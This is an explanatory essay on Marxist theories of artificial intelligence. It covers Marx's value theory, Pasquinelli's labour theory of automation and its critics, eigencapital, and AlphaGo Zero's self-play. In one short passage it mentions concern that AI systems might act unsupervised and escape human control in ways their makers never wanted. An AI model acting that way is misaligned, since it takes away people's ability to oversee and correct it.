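# Marxist Theories of Artificial Intelligence and Their Explanation of AGI Talk

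## What must a reader know of Marx and of machine learning to follow the debate?

Marxist theories of artificial intelligence (AI) explain the technology through the economic system that produces it. Writers in this tradition describe AI as work that machines have taken over, as infrastructure controlled by a few companies, and as an industry that depends on mines, power stations and large numbers of low-paid workers. They also try to explain why companies, investors and governments talk so much about machines that would match or surpass human beings, and about the danger that such machines might kill everyone. The vocabulary comes from Karl Marx (1818–1883), the German philosopher and economist whose main work, *Capital*, came out in three volumes between 1867 and 1894. Several of his terms look like everyday words but have narrower meanings, and much of the later argument depends on those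 meanings.

### Labour-power, value and surplus-value

In *Capital Volume One* (1867), Marx asks how employers can regularly make a profit if everything on a market sells for what it is worth, since such exchanges should leave nobody with more than they put in. He finds the answer in one unusual commodity, labour-power, which is the capacity to work, mental as well as physical. Labour is the use of that capacity. A worker sells the capacity for a limited time, such as a day, and the employer puts it to use. For such a market to exist, workers must be legally free to sell their capacity, as slaves are not, and must have little else to sell because they own no land, tools or materials to make their own goods.

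The value of this commodity follows Marx's general rule for commodities, which he sets out in the book's opening section, *The Two Factors of a Commodity*. He separates a thing's usefulness, its use-value, from its value. Air and wild meadows are useful but have no value in his sense, because no one worked to make them. A commodity's value depends on the labour time socially necessary to produce it, which is the time a worker of average skill needs with the methods normal at that moment. A slow worker therefore does not make more valuable goods. Marx estimates that the arrival of power looms in England halved the labour needed to turn yarn into cloth. Hand-loom weavers took as long as before, but an hour of their work now counted as half an hour, so their product lost half its value.

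Value in this sense differs from price. In *Why Machines Don't Create Value*, a defence of Marx's theory, Wright (2021) notes that prices and labour values generally differ, and that Marx treats them as proportional in the first volume of *Capital* only to simplify the argument.

The rule applies to labour-power too. Its value is the labour time that goes into the food, housing, clothing and fuel a worker lives on, plus the cost of raising the children who will replace today's workers and of any training. What counts as a necessity depends on the country and its history, not just on what bare survival requires, so the value of labour-power contains what Marx calls a "historical and moral element".

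Surplus-value arises because a worker can add more value in a day than a day's upkeep costs. Marx gives the example of a cotton spinner. The goods the spinner needs for a day take six hours of labour to produce, and six hours of labour correspond to 3 shillings, so the employer pays a wage of 3 shillings. If the spinner worked only six hours, the employer would just get the money back. But the employer has bought the whole day, and the spinner works twelve hours, using up 20 shillings' worth of cotton and 4 shillings' worth of spindle. With the wage, the employer spends 27 shillings. Twelve hours of spinning add 6 shillings to the 24 already in the materials, and the yarn sells for 30. The extra 3 shillings are surplus-value, the value workers add beyond the value of their wages, which for Marx is the source of all profit. It doesn't depend on cheating, since the employer paid the full value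 of the cotton, the spindle and the labour-power.

An employer can raise surplus-value by lengthening the working day, which Marx calls absolute surplus-value. Laws, exhaustion and the 24 hours in a day limit that method. Relative surplus-value comes from shortening the part of the day that covers the wage while the day's length stays the same. In Marx's example, a worker spends ten hours of a twelve-hour day covering the wage and two hours producing a surplus. If better methods make the worker's necessities one-tenth cheaper, nine hours cover the wage and three are left over. The worker lives as before, and the surplus has grown by half. This works only if productivity rises in the industries that supply workers' necessities, or that supply those industries with tools and materials. Software would therefore lower the value of labour-power if it made groceries cheaper to distribute, but not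 if it made yachts cheaper to design. Employers need not intend this result, since each adopts better methods to undersell rivals.

Marx then divides an employer's spending into two parts, according to what happens to its value during production. Constant capital, written *c*, is money spent on machines, buildings, energy and materials. Variable capital, *v*, is money spent on wages. A machine that costs £1,000 and lasts 1,000 days adds £1 a day to the value of what it helps to make. Marx insists that it can never add more than it cost, however useful it is. The prices of constant capital can still change. If a bad harvest doubles the price of cotton, yarn becomes more expensive, but the change comes from growing the cotton, not from spinning it. Wages are "variable" because the labour they buy can add more value than the wage.

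The distinction applies readily to AI. For a company that builds AI systems, chips, data centres and electricity are constant capital (*c*), and the pay of its engineers and data labellers is variable capital (*v*). A law firm that hires fewer junior lawyers and buys an AI subscription instead has moved money from *v* to *c*. There is a separate dispute about whether a sufficiently capable machine would still count as constant capital or could create value itself.

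Marx also describes this contrast as one between living and dead labour. Living labour is work going on now, and dead labour is past work stored in machines and materials. A spindle holds the work of the people who mined the ore, smelted the steel and shaped the part. Marx counts this earlier work towards value in the same way as later work, just as the first day's work on a house counts as much as the last day's. But dead labour needs people to put it to use, since unused iron rusts and unused yarn rots. On Marx's account, only living labour adds new value.

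The economics taught at most universities contradicts this. In the standard theory, which Wright describes and rejects, every factor of production contributes to output, so adding a little machinery yields a little more product, and the owners' income appears to correspond to that contribution. Readers can follow the Marxist writers on AI without deciding who is right. Some of these writers' claims, especially those about long-run profit, depend on the labour theory of value, but others, such as those about who owns the machines or who does the hidden work, do not.

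### The rate of profit

Investors want to know what they earn on everything they have laid out, machinery included. Marx therefore divides surplus-value by the whole of the capital:

rate of profit = s / (c + v)

This differs from the rate of surplus-value, *s*/*v*, which compares the surplus with wages alone. The starting case below comes from Marx's *Capital Vol. III*, which his collaborator Friedrich Engels put together from Marx's manuscripts and published in 1894.

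| Case | c | v | s | s/v | s/(c+v) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 80 | 20 | 20 | 100% | 20% |
| More machinery, same wages and surplus | 180 | 20 | 20 | 100% | 10% |
| More machinery, surplus doubled | 180 | 20 | 40 | 200% | 20% |

In the middle case, the employer has added 100 of machinery and materials. The workers add as much value as before and the surplus is still 20, but the capital is now 200, so the rate of profit halves. This is the core of Marx's argument that mechanisation tends to lower the rate of profit. Each firm has good reason to replace workers with machines, but in his theory profit comes only from the workers.

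The last row shows why the fall need not happen. The extra surplus could come from more work or from cheaper necessities. Suppose, as Marx does, that the 20 of wages employs 20 workers, who together create 40 of new value. To leave a surplus of 40 on the same wages, they would have to create 60 by working 50% longer or 50% more intensely. The surplus could also rise through relative surplus-value. If workers' necessities become a third cheaper, the same 20 will hire 30 workers, who create 60 of new value and leave 40 for the employer.

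If a firm keeps the same 20 workers, working the same hours at the same pace, they create 40 in new value, however it is divided between wages and surplus-value. Surplus-value therefore cannot exceed 40 even if wages fall to nothing, and once *c* passes 200, no wage cut can bring the rate of profit back to 20%. Marx's expectation of a long-run fall in the rate rests largely on this limit, because the quantity of machinery has no limit comparable to the number of hours in a day.

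But more machinery does not always mean more value in machinery, because the progress that fills a factory with equipment also makes each piece cheaper to produce. Marx lists this cheapening of machines and materials among the counteracting influences in *Capital Vol. III*, along with longer hours, wages below the value of labour-power and foreign trade. If the equipment in the middle row came to cost 80 instead of 180, the rate would return to 20% with no change for the workers. The outcome therefore depends on whether firms add machinery faster than machinery gets cheaper. The formula does not determine this, so whether the rate has actually fallen has to be checked against statistics. Marx spoke of a tendency, and later Marxists disagree about even that. Reading Capital's *The Law Itself*, a commentary on the chapter, records that the economist Michael Heinrich rejects the law and that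 others have defended it against him.

Total profit can grow even as the rate of profit falls. In another of Marx's examples, a country's constant capital grows from 4 million to 15 million while wages and surplus-value each grow from 2 million to 3 million. Total profit rises by half, but the rate drops from 33⅓% to 16⅔%. A company can therefore report record earnings while each new dollar of investment brings in less than the last, which matters for any argument about investment in AI.

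### The "Fragment on Machines" and the general intellect

Ten years before *Capital*, Marx filled seven notebooks with drafts that editors later titled the *Grundrisse* ("outlines"). The text that Marxist writers on automation quote most is about twenty pages from these notebooks, now known as *The Fragment on Machines* (1858). In it, Marx describes the change from the hand tool, which a worker guides with skill, to an automatic system of machinery, in which the skill seems to be in the machine. The worker steps to the side of production and becomes its "watchman and regulator". In Marx's account, workers do not themselves hold the scientific knowledge that makes the machine run, and they experience it as a power belonging to the machine, and so to the machine's owner.

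Marx goes much further, arguing from this that as industry develops, wealth comes to depend less on the hours people work and more on the general state of science and technology. Yet an economy that runs on value still measures wealth by hours of labour. Employers keep reducing the labour that each product needs, even though their profits depend on labour. Marx thought this contradiction would eventually destroy production for exchange, and that a society which owned its machines in common could turn the hours saved into free time for people to develop their abilities.

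Marx uses the phrase "general intellect" once in the *Grundrisse*, writing it in English. He says there that machines are products of the human brain and hand, and that their spread indicates how far "general social knowledge has become a direct force of production". The general intellect is this shared knowledge, partly built into machinery and partly present in the way people work together. The passage appeals to people writing about AI because companies build AI systems from enormous quantities of text and images that other people made.

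It is less clear how much the passage can support. The Italian philosopher Matteo Pasquinelli (2019), in *On the origins of Marx's general intellect*, traces the phrase to the British debate over machinery and popular education in the 1820s, particularly an 1824 book by the socialist William Thompson, who warned that knowledge could be detached from workers and turned against them. Pasquinelli also argues that Marx gave up the prediction of collapse. In *Capital*, new knowledge helps employers extract more relative surplus-value instead of bringing the system down. Spence (2019) is harsher in *Marx against Marx*, where he considers the text out of step with Marx's main line of thought and concerned chiefly with fixed capital (machinery and other lasting equipment) rather than the general intellect.

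The text's reception adds to the difficulty. The notebooks first appeared in Moscow in 1939, and a complete English translation followed only in 1973. Raniero Panzieri gave the "Fragment" its name and made it a separate text when he printed an Italian version in a left-wing journal in 1964. Since then each generation has read its own technology into it, from assembly-line robots to the internet. The Italian philosopher Paolo Virno compared this habit to westerns in which the hero, when in trouble, quotes the Old Testament. It seems safest to treat the "Fragment" as a hypothesis Marx tried out, and to give *Capital* precedence where the two conflict.

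### Ideology, machine learning and AGI

Marxists use "ideology" to mean ideas that grow out of an economic order and make that order look natural, fair or inevitable. People who hold such ideas are usually sincere, and the ideas may be partly true. For example, a wage contract is an agreement between legal equals, but someone who looks only at the contract will miss the hours of surplus labour that follow it. A Marxist who calls a belief ideological is explaining why it is widespread and whom it helps, which does not by itself show that the belief is false.

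Most current AI rests on machine learning. A model is a very large mathematical function containing billions of adjustable numbers, which engineers use a program to set automatically. The program runs examples, called the training data, through the function, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and shifts every number slightly to reduce the error. It does this repeatedly, and the trained model is the function with the resulting numbers. For the language models behind today's chatbots, the longest stage is usually pretraining, in which the model predicts the next fragment of text across a large share of everything people have put online. Reinforcement learning typically comes afterwards. The model attempts tasks, the attempts are scored, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score may come from human raters, another model, or an automatic check, such as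 whether a computer program runs correctly. Pretraining depends directly on what people have already written, but reinforcement learning with automatic checks can reward solutions that no person has written down.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. This definition doesn't specify what "most" covers or which people set the standard, and companies and forecasters have used the term differently. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects, as might happen if people survived but lost control of their future for good. Those who think AI poses such a risk mostly have in mind systems at or beyond AGI that pursue goals their makers did not intend or serve people who mean harm.

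Most Marxist discussion of AI refers to three books. In *Inhuman Power* (2019), Nick Dyer-Witheford, Atle Mikkola Kjøsen and James Steinhoff argue that AI could become infrastructure on which all business depends, and that in the extreme case it might allow capital to do without human workers. In *Atlas of AI* (2021), Kate Crawford traces AI to the minerals, energy, personal data and poorly paid work that go into it. In *The Eye of the Master* (2023), Matteo Pasquinelli argues that the design of AI comes from how people had already organised and divided their work.

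## Does AI copy the organisation of labour, as Pasquinelli argues?

In *The Eye of the Master*, Pasquinelli (2023) argues that AI was modelled on the way people had already organised their work, not on the brain, as the name "neural network" suggests and as many researchers imply when they describe their aim as reproducing human intelligence. His labour theory of automation holds that machines take their design from an existing division of labour. He gives the example of driving. Few people in the twentieth century would have called a lorry driver an intellectual worker, but companies that tried to build self-driving cars found out how much a driver has to judge, partly by the traffic code and partly by unwritten local habits. Pasquinelli concludes that all work has a logic of its own, which workers develop before an engineer puts it into a machine. The "master" of his title is the factory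 owner, who planned each person's task and could once watch the whole workshop at a glance.

### From the pin factory to the Difference Engine

The theory is older than Marx. In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), the economist Adam Smith described how a workshop produces more pins when each worker performs one step instead of making whole pins. Smith also thought that this division led to the invention of labour-saving machines. A device that only cuts wire to length is much easier to design than one that makes an entire pin. In 1832, the English mathematician Charles Babbage generalised the idea, describing a machine as a set of simple tools, one for each step of the divided work, joined together and driven by a single source of power. In *The Labor Theory of AI*, a review of Pasquinelli's book, Tarnoff (2025) sums up this sequence by saying that managers first make the work more mechanical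 and then delegate it to machines.

Babbage believed that the rule also held for mental work, and his example came from France. In the 1790s the mathematician Gaspard de Prony had to produce huge tables of logarithms for the revolutionary government. He split the job among three groups. A few experts chose the formulas, a middle group prepared the starting numbers, and a large number of clerks only added and subtracted.

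The clerks needed only addition because they used the method of differences. The gaps between the square numbers 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25 are 3, 5, 7 and 9, and the gaps between those gaps are always 2. A clerk can therefore find the next square without multiplying, by adding 2 to the last gap to get 11, then adding 11 to 25 to get 36. The method works for any polynomial (a sum of powers of *x*), though higher powers need more levels of gaps. Logarithms are not polynomials, but a polynomial closely approximates them over a short stretch of the table, so the experts only had to supply a new one for each stretch.

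Babbage's Difference Engine, which he began designing around 1820, mechanised the clerks' part of this scheme. Columns of toothed wheels held the numbers, and the machine added each column to the next. The British government paid for the work because its navy and merchant fleet needed accurate tables to find their position at sea. Babbage completed only a small prototype. Tarnoff recounts that Babbage struggled to make the gears carry a digit from one column to the next, and that the government withdrew its funding in 1842. By then Babbage was planning the Analytical Engine, which users could have programmed for any calculation, but he never built it.

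The labour theory fits the Difference Engine closely. The machine was meant to do the job of de Prony's lowest-ranking group, by the same steps, but not the experts' job.

Babbage also noticed that dividing a job lowers its labour cost. Someone who makes the whole product must have enough skill for the hardest step, and the employer pays for that skill even during the easy steps. If the work is split, the employer can buy only the skill each step requires. Suppose a job takes ten hours, of which two need an expert at £30 an hour and eight need only a beginner at £10. Hiring an expert for the whole job costs £300, while splitting it between an expert and a beginner costs £140. The American Marxist Harry Braverman named this the "Babbage principle" in 1974. In Marx's terms, it reduces the variable capital needed for the same amount of product.

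Pasquinelli's argument also depends on the idea that the division of labour is a way of measuring workers. To divide work in this way, a manager has to grade every task by difficulty and put a price on it. When a machine takes over one of those tasks, the owner can measure it against what the task used to cost. Marx read Babbage and reversed the argument, reasoning that if machines copy the way people work together, then the workers as a group are their true inventors. According to Pasquinelli, this is why Marx replaced the "general intellect" in *Capital* with the "collective worker", the whole body of people who cooperate in production, together with their machines.

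### From the perceptron to foundation models

The second half of the book moves to the mid-twentieth-century United States, where psychologists and engineers built the ancestors of today's AI. In the concluding chapter, *The Automation of General Intelligence*, Pasquinelli (2023) connects the two periods by comparing kinds of organisation. A machine that follows rules can imitate a workshop, because a workshop resembles a list of instructions, but describing a worldwide economy this way would take an impossible number of rules. Researchers facing such problems became interested in systems that organise themselves, such as brains and markets. Some took up connectionism, in which a network of simple units learns by changing the strength of its connections. The free-market economist Friedrich Hayek had published a similar theory of the mind in 1952.

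The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt invented the first artificial neural network that could learn, the perceptron, in 1957. The US Navy helped pay for it, hoping to detect enemy vessels automatically. Omodeo, in *The Social Dialectics of AI* (2024), describes the first machine, the Mark I. It had a camera of 20 by 20 light sensors, whose signals passed through a layer of "associative" units to "response" units that gave a yes-or-no answer.

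In simplified form, the perceptron multiplies the brightness of each of the 400 points by a weight and adds up the results:

*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₄₀₀*x*₄₀₀

If the total exceeds a threshold, the answer is "ship", and otherwise "not a ship". After a wrong answer, the machine changes the weights a little in the direction that would have made the answer right. In the Mark I, the adjustable weights applied to the associative units instead of the raw image, but the principle is the same. Geometrically, each picture is a point in a space of 400 dimensions, one for each sensor, and learning means shifting a flat boundary until the ships lie on one side of it.

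Pasquinelli traces this geometry to psychometrics, the measurement of mental abilities through tests. Around 1900 the English psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others, and he attributed this to a common factor he called general intelligence. The American Louis Thurstone thought that one factor was too few. Parabola (2024), a mathematics magazine, explains his reasoning with the example of highly intelligent people who have no aptitude for mathematics. Both men used factor analysis, which represents each person as a point with one coordinate for every test and finds a small number of directions that account for most of the differences between people. A person's score on each test becomes a weighted sum of a few underlying factors, plus an error.

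On Pasquinelli's account, Rosenblatt applied to pictures a method that psychometricians had used on people, with points of light in place of test scores. The method is connected with labour because the tests were used to grade workers. In 1919, for example, the psychologist Lewis Terman assigned people with an IQ of 75 or below to unskilled work. If Rosenblatt's perceptron descends from these tests, it belongs to the same history as Babbage's pricing of tasks.

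The perceptron resembles factor analysis, but the resemblance doesn't show that one came from the other. Factor analysis summarises scores without any right answers to aim for, while the perceptron learns from its mistakes. Weighted sums and spaces of many dimensions were also familiar to physicists and engineers, so Rosenblatt could have met them elsewhere. Better evidence for a link is that he trained as a psychologist when psychometrics was becoming dominant in American departments. However, his own description points towards biology. In *The Perceptron*, Rosenblatt (1958) presented his theory as one about "a hypothetical nervous system" and wrote that the analogy with biological systems "should be readily apparent".

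In the introduction to his book, Pasquinelli writes as if the statistical origin displaced the biological one. He is more careful in the conclusion, where he says that Rosenblatt drew on theories of how the brain rewires itself as well as on psychometrics. The evidence supports this milder version. *Perceptron* (Mosteirin and Dobson, 2025), a book of poetry and critical biography, also agrees with it and traces Rosenblatt's invention to an "interdisciplinary mix of ideas".

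The last step concerns foundation models, which are large networks that a company trains once on very broad data and then adapts to many uses. Unlike a loom, which embodies one arrangement of tasks and can do little else, a foundation model can translate, answer questions and describe pictures. Pasquinelli calls this "the automation of automation". Babbage had to study what the clerks did, find the pattern and design a mechanism to reproduce it. With machine learning, engineers supply examples, and the training procedure finds the pattern and sets the mechanism, so the work of analysing how a job is done is also automated.

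### Four claims that need separate evidence

The argument so far combines four claims: that people developed computing and AI to automate and control work, that the machine's internal design mirrors a division of labour, that models hold what people have learned and done, and that AI will never become autonomous. The evidence for each claim is different, so a reader can accept any of them and reject the others.

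Pasquinelli's historical claim holds for Babbage. Tarnoff argues that the core innovations in the working computers of the 1940s met military needs, such as breaking codes, aiming artillery and designing the hydrogen bomb, and that business adopted them later. Employers do use computers to discipline workers, but he considers this one use among many. Gamonal (2026), a professor of labour law, also thinks, in a review of *The Eye of the Master*, that weapons deserve as much weight as the division of labour.

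A computer built for the military could still have been modelled on the organisation of labour. Before the US Army paid for an electronic computer, it employed teams of people, many of them women, to calculate artillery tables by hand, much as de Prony had. But the army wanted its tables sooner, and Pasquinelli's account of the master's eye requires it to have wanted more power over the people who calculated them.

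The claim about design has the weakest support. Each part of the Difference Engine corresponds to something a clerk did, but it is much harder to say which workers the sensory, associative and response units of a perceptron stand for. Tarnoff illustrates the difference by saying that he could write out the exact route from his house to a reader's, but could not write instructions that teach the reader to drive. Babbage's method works only after someone has broken a job into simple steps, whereas a neural network learns from many examples of the finished job, so it can handle activities that nobody has managed to break down.

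*Unlearning Machines* (2024), Rob Lucas's admiring essay in New Left Review, likewise finds the attempt to tie the perceptron to the division of labour "less well-developed" than the rest. Pasquinelli would answer that looms and neural networks are alike in a more general way, because both imitate an outside arrangement of "space, time, relations, and operations". That is true, but it is too broad to show that AI copies the organisation of labour. A network that learns to forecast the weather from past measurements, for example, imitates the atmosphere, which is not a division of labour.

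A further difficulty is that, as Tarnoff puts it, "not even the master can see inside" a large language model. A factory owner in Babbage's time could see every step of the work and knew what each one cost, which made the division of labour useful for control. But nobody can fully follow how a large language model arrives at a particular answer.

The claim about content is much stronger. Language models learn from text people wrote, and image classifiers from pictures people labelled. ImageNet, the collection of labelled images behind the 2012 breakthrough, relied heavily on workers hired by the task through Amazon's Mechanical Turk website. Pasquinelli is right that histories that present AI as a series of mathematical achievements leave these people out.

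The problem is that Pasquinelli uses "labour" more broadly than Marx did. For Marx, labour is the use of a capacity that workers sell for a wage. Pasquinelli also counts cultural heritage, social behaviour and everyday communication. A language model certainly draws on all of these, but the claim then becomes that models encode what people have said and done, which non-Marxists can also accept. Tarnoff points out that Hayek, a fierce opponent of socialism, could have made the same argument, since he also believed that knowledge is scattered among millions of people and that no one directs it. The claim also fits programs that improve through self-play less well, because they do not need human examples in the same way.

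Pasquinelli is boldest about AI's limits, calling the idea that AI may one day become autonomous "pure fantasy" in the description of *The Eye of the Master* (2023) on his website. In the book's introduction, he says that AI companies will always need workers to produce data and maintain their systems. He gives good evidence that they needed these workers when he wrote. Showing that they always will requires an argument about what future systems could do, which a history of where earlier systems came from cannot provide.

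In a friendly review, *Matteo Pasquinelli's The Eye of the Master* (2023), Levant asks whether human intelligence might also come from absorbing social practices, as the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky believed. If it does, people and AI systems both owe their intelligence to society. People still act on their own, so a social origin cannot be what prevents a machine from doing so.

"Autonomous" can also mean either economically independent or able to act without supervision. An AI system might depend on human society for its chips, electricity and training data and still carry out a long task unsupervised. Pasquinelli's evidence concerns economic dependence. People who worry about AI escaping human control mostly have unsupervised action in mind, and a system that relied on thousands of workers could still act in ways none of them wanted.

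### The reviews, and the quarrel over labour and value

Several reviewers of *The Eye of the Master* objected to its subtitle, *A Social History of Artificial Intelligence*, because workers hardly appear in the book. Kohlbry (2024) writes that its method does not raise the voices of people these technologies have impoverished, and that most of the book is a history of ideas. Marziali (2025) regrets the absence of workers' movements and the everyday use of machines, and wonders whether the theory would hold up if someone examined them. Lucas, in New Left Review, agrees that the book contains little social history in the ordinary sense, but adds that such a history would be hard to write about a technology that spent decades inside universities and research laboratories.

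More fundamentally, Kohlbry also argues that Pasquinelli's account of the perceptron does not explain concretely how the social relations of production drive the development of machines, which is what the labour theory is supposed to explain. He also notes that Pasquinelli promises to find the model for AI in work, but ends up treating AI as modelled on artificial neural networks, a scientific abstraction.

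In *30-Second Book Review No.3*, Hall (2024) reviews Pasquinelli's book by mockingly instructing a chatbot to write a monograph that settles the politics of AI in advance. The monograph is to build on a nineteenth-century theory of automation and repeat stock terms such as "ideology", "dialectic" and "praxis". The review is unfair to the book's archival work on Babbage and on the sources of the general intellect. But it raises the question of what Pasquinelli could have found in the history of AI that would have counted against his theory, and the book gives no clear answer.

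Pasquinelli replied angrily to Kohlbry within weeks, in *Beyond the Schism of Value Form and Labor Form in AI Studies* (2024). He says the review turns his politics upside down and that he never intended to interview workers or write a sociology of labour. He describes the book as a "socio-technical" history meant to show that people at the bottom of society contributed knowledge to science and technology, which he considers a greater recognition than describing their suffering. This is a reasonable answer to the complaint about missing voices, but it does little to address the complaint about missing explanations. Most of the reply concerns a theoretical dispute that he believes lies behind the review.

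The dispute is about which part of capitalism gives modern technology and thought their shape. Pasquinelli defends a labour-form theory, in which the shape comes from how people divide and coordinate their work in production. Value-form theorists look instead to exchange, where money makes unlike things, such as a loaf and a knife, comparable by abstracting from their differences. Some of them believe that this kind of abstraction has spread from the market into the rest of culture. The German Marxist Alfred Sohn-Rethel, for instance, connected the abstract concepts of Greek philosophy with the first coins, which appeared at about the same time. More recently, Seb Franklin has explained digital technology by a similar correspondence between information and value. Kohlbry's own earlier work compares the structure of language with that of commodities.

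Pasquinelli objects that these are only analogies. Two things can have a similar structure, and even appear in the same period, without one causing the other. A similarity may suggest a hypothesis, but a historian then has to find the steps that lead from money to philosophy or from prices to software. Pasquinelli admits that labour theorists have made the same mistake. In 1934 Franz Borkenau derived the mechanical world view of early modern science directly from the division of labour in workshops. Henryk Grossmann, a fellow Marxist, called this superficial because Borkenau had skipped the economic and technical developments in between.

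This is a good standard, and Pasquinelli's book meets it only in part. His account of the Difference Engine meets it, since Babbage knew of de Prony's scheme and set out to mechanise it. His claim that tests of mental ability influenced the perceptron is plausible and has some biographical support. His evidence that the division of labour shaped the inner structure of modern neural networks is mainly a resemblance between the two.

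The choice between the two theories also has political consequences. If AI takes its shape from people working together, workers have some claim to it and could perhaps rebuild it for other purposes, a possibility that Levant counts among the book's main attractions. If it takes its shape from money and commodities, there is less to reclaim, and any alternative would have to begin by abolishing wage labour. Pasquinelli shares that goal and says that the two theories can hardly be separated, but he has not yet explained how to combine them.

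### The theory after the Deutscher lecture

The book won the Deutscher Memorial Prize, an award for Marxist scholarship, and Pasquinelli had the chance to attempt the combination in his prize lecture in London on 7 November 2025. *Vectors for Workers* (Pasquinelli, 2025) sorts explanations of automation into four groups, only one of which is the labour theory.

| Type of theory | What drives or shapes automation | Example |
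|---|---|---|
| Standpoint | Conflict between social groups | Employers bring in machines to defeat strikes |
| Labour | The existing division of tasks | Babbage mechanises the clerks' arithmetic |
| Metric | Instruments for measuring work and ability | Mental tests lead to the perceptron |
| Value | The pursuit of surplus-value | Mill owners choose steam over water power |

The steam example comes from the historian Andreas Malm. He argues that British mill owners adopted steam because it let them move their factories close to towns and impose a strict working day, not because it was cheaper or more productive than water. In this type of explanation, owners select a technology that suits them, and it does not matter who designed it or why.

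An argument from selection would avoid the objections to the book. Even if Rosenblatt was trying to model a nervous system and the navy wanted to find ships, companies could still have adopted neural networks decades later because the technology saved them wages. This explanation of why AI spread would be Marxist and would fit the military history that Tarnoff and Gamonal describe, but it would not require the network to resemble a division of labour.

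Pasquinelli does not take this option. He wants an "organic" theory in which every machine embodies forms of social conflict, labour, measurement and value at once. To build it, he asserts a "structural isomorphism", or sameness of structure, between labour, automation and the commodity, although he had criticised value-form theorists the year before for reasoning in this way. He also writes that all knowledge is "a division of labour at large". This definition is so broad that anything a model learns counts as a division of labour, which makes Hall's complaint harder to dismiss.

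In the lecture, Pasquinelli also changes his emphasis on who loses work. In 2023 he argued that algorithms were replacing managers first, as when a ride-hailing app gives drivers the instructions a dispatcher used to give, while insecure jobs multiplied. Two years later, he describes the release of ChatGPT as the symbolic end of the "knowledge society", whose supporters had underestimated how easily knowledge work could be automated. He now says that AI replaces workers in the short run and moves them into new jobs in the long run. He still holds that automation is never autonomous, citing model collapse, the decline of models trained on other models' output. He also places AI within the long waves of growth and stagnation studied by the Belgian Marxist Ernest Mandel.

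His most original proposals concern measurement. A token is the fragment of text, often a word or part of one, that a language model reads or produces, and AI companies charge by the token. Pasquinelli interprets tokens as units of "microtasks", the small pieces of work that models learn from people and then perform in their place. On this view, a translator who pays for an AI service is buying back small pieces of work that translators once did. He finds it paradoxical that people must now pay to automate part of their own jobs to keep working.

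This describes the business well, but tokens are a poor measure of labour. One model may answer a tax question in 500 tokens while another reasons at length and uses 20,000. The customer gets one answer either way, so the second model has not done forty times as much work. Marx measured value by the labour time that a product normally requires, which cannot be worked out from a token count. A token is more like a kilowatt-hour, which measures how much electricity a factory's machines used, not how much work they saved.

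The other proposal is "eigencapital", also called vector capital. The word comes from the sociologists Marion Fourcade and Kieran Healy, who applied it to people. Companies combine many facts about a person into a summary of their position in society, and a favourable summary, such as a good credit score, can work like wealth. The prefix refers to eigenvectors. An eigenvector of a table of numbers *A* is a direction *v* that *A* stretches or shrinks without turning, so that *Av* = *λv*, where *λ* is the scaling factor. When the table records how people's characteristics vary together, the eigenvectors with the largest *λ* show the directions in which people differ most. Spearman and Thurstone looked for something similar in their test scores.

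Pasquinelli transfers the term "eigencapital" from people to AI models. He defines a model's eigencapital as the ratio between the number of its parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and the dimension of its dataset. He regards this ratio as an index of how far living labour has turned into dead labour, and says it is related to calculating relative surplus-value.

Pasquinelli's definition of eigencapital does not measure relative surplus-value. If "dimension" means size, a model with 100 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens of training text has a ratio of 0.05. Training the same model on 10 trillion tokens lowers the ratio to 0.01, even though the model has absorbed five times as much text. Relative surplus-value depends on the hours that workers spend covering their own wages, and the ratio includes neither wages nor hours. Engineers also do not usually compute eigenvectors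 to train a neural network. To connect eigencapital to relative surplus-value, someone would have to show how a change in the ratio affects the cost of workers' necessities, and Pasquinelli has not yet done so.

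## Do systems that learn without human examples refute the labour view?

Self-play, in which a system improves by playing against copies of itself or setting problems for them, is one way to test the labour view. Pasquinelli describes large AI models as able to imitate "labor and collective behaviors at large". If machine learning only imitates, a program with no record of how people perform a task should have nothing to learn from, and it should not outperform the best people.

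Pasquinelli does not state this prediction, and he could make only the weaker claim that AI needs human work to get started. The stronger claim also would not fail just because a program beat some of the people it had copied. If ten chess players tend to blunder in different positions, a program that always plays the majority's choice will avoid most of their blunders and may beat all ten. A clean test of the stronger claim needs a program that beats everyone without having seen any human games.

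### Go without human games

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, ran this test in 2017 with the board game Go, in which two players place stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround territory. Its first strong program, AlphaGo, used a neural network that learned to predict human experts' moves and then improved by playing against itself. In March 2016 a version of AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) suggested that training on expert games might limit how strong a program could become. DeepMind therefore built a successor, AlphaGo Zero, that trained without any human games.

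AlphaGo Zero starts with a network whose adjustable numbers are random, so its outputs are useless at first. Given a board position, the network produces a probability *p* for each move and a forecast *v* of the result, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win.

Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations. Each one follows a line of play until it reaches a position the search has not yet covered, which the network then evaluates. At every step, it takes the move with the highest *Q* + *U*. *Q* is the average forecast from earlier simulations that went through that move. *U* is an exploration bonus that is larger for moves with a high *p* and shrinks with each visit. Moves that keep leading to good positions collect the most visits, and the share of visits each move receives, *π*, is usually a better guide than the network's original probabilities.

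Suppose the network gives move A 80% and move B 20%, but the lines that begin with A turn out badly, and 1,200 of the 1,600 simulations go through B. The search now gives B 75% and A 25%. The program chooses its moves this way for both sides until the game ends, and the rules determine the result *z*, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training then adjusts the network to reduce the following quantity, along with a small penalty on large weights:

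(*z* − *v*)² − Σ *π* log *p*

The first term is the error in the forecast. The second is smallest when the network's probabilities match those from the search. In the example, the second term falls from 1.26 to 0.56 as the network's probabilities for A and B move from 80/20 to 25/75. The network can then find B without a search, so the next search starts from better probabilities and gets further. After each stretch of training, the new network plays 400 games against the best network so far and replaces it if the new one wins more than 55% of them.

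After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero overtook the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it beat that version 100–0. DeepMind then trained a larger network for 40 days and 29 million games. This version won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 online. AlphaGo Master used the same learning method but started from human games and used features that people had designed.

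In another experiment in the paper, the team trained a network of the same design to imitate human players by predicting the moves in a collection of human games. It predicted human experts' moves better than the self-taught network did, but the self-taught player beat it within 24 hours of starting to train.

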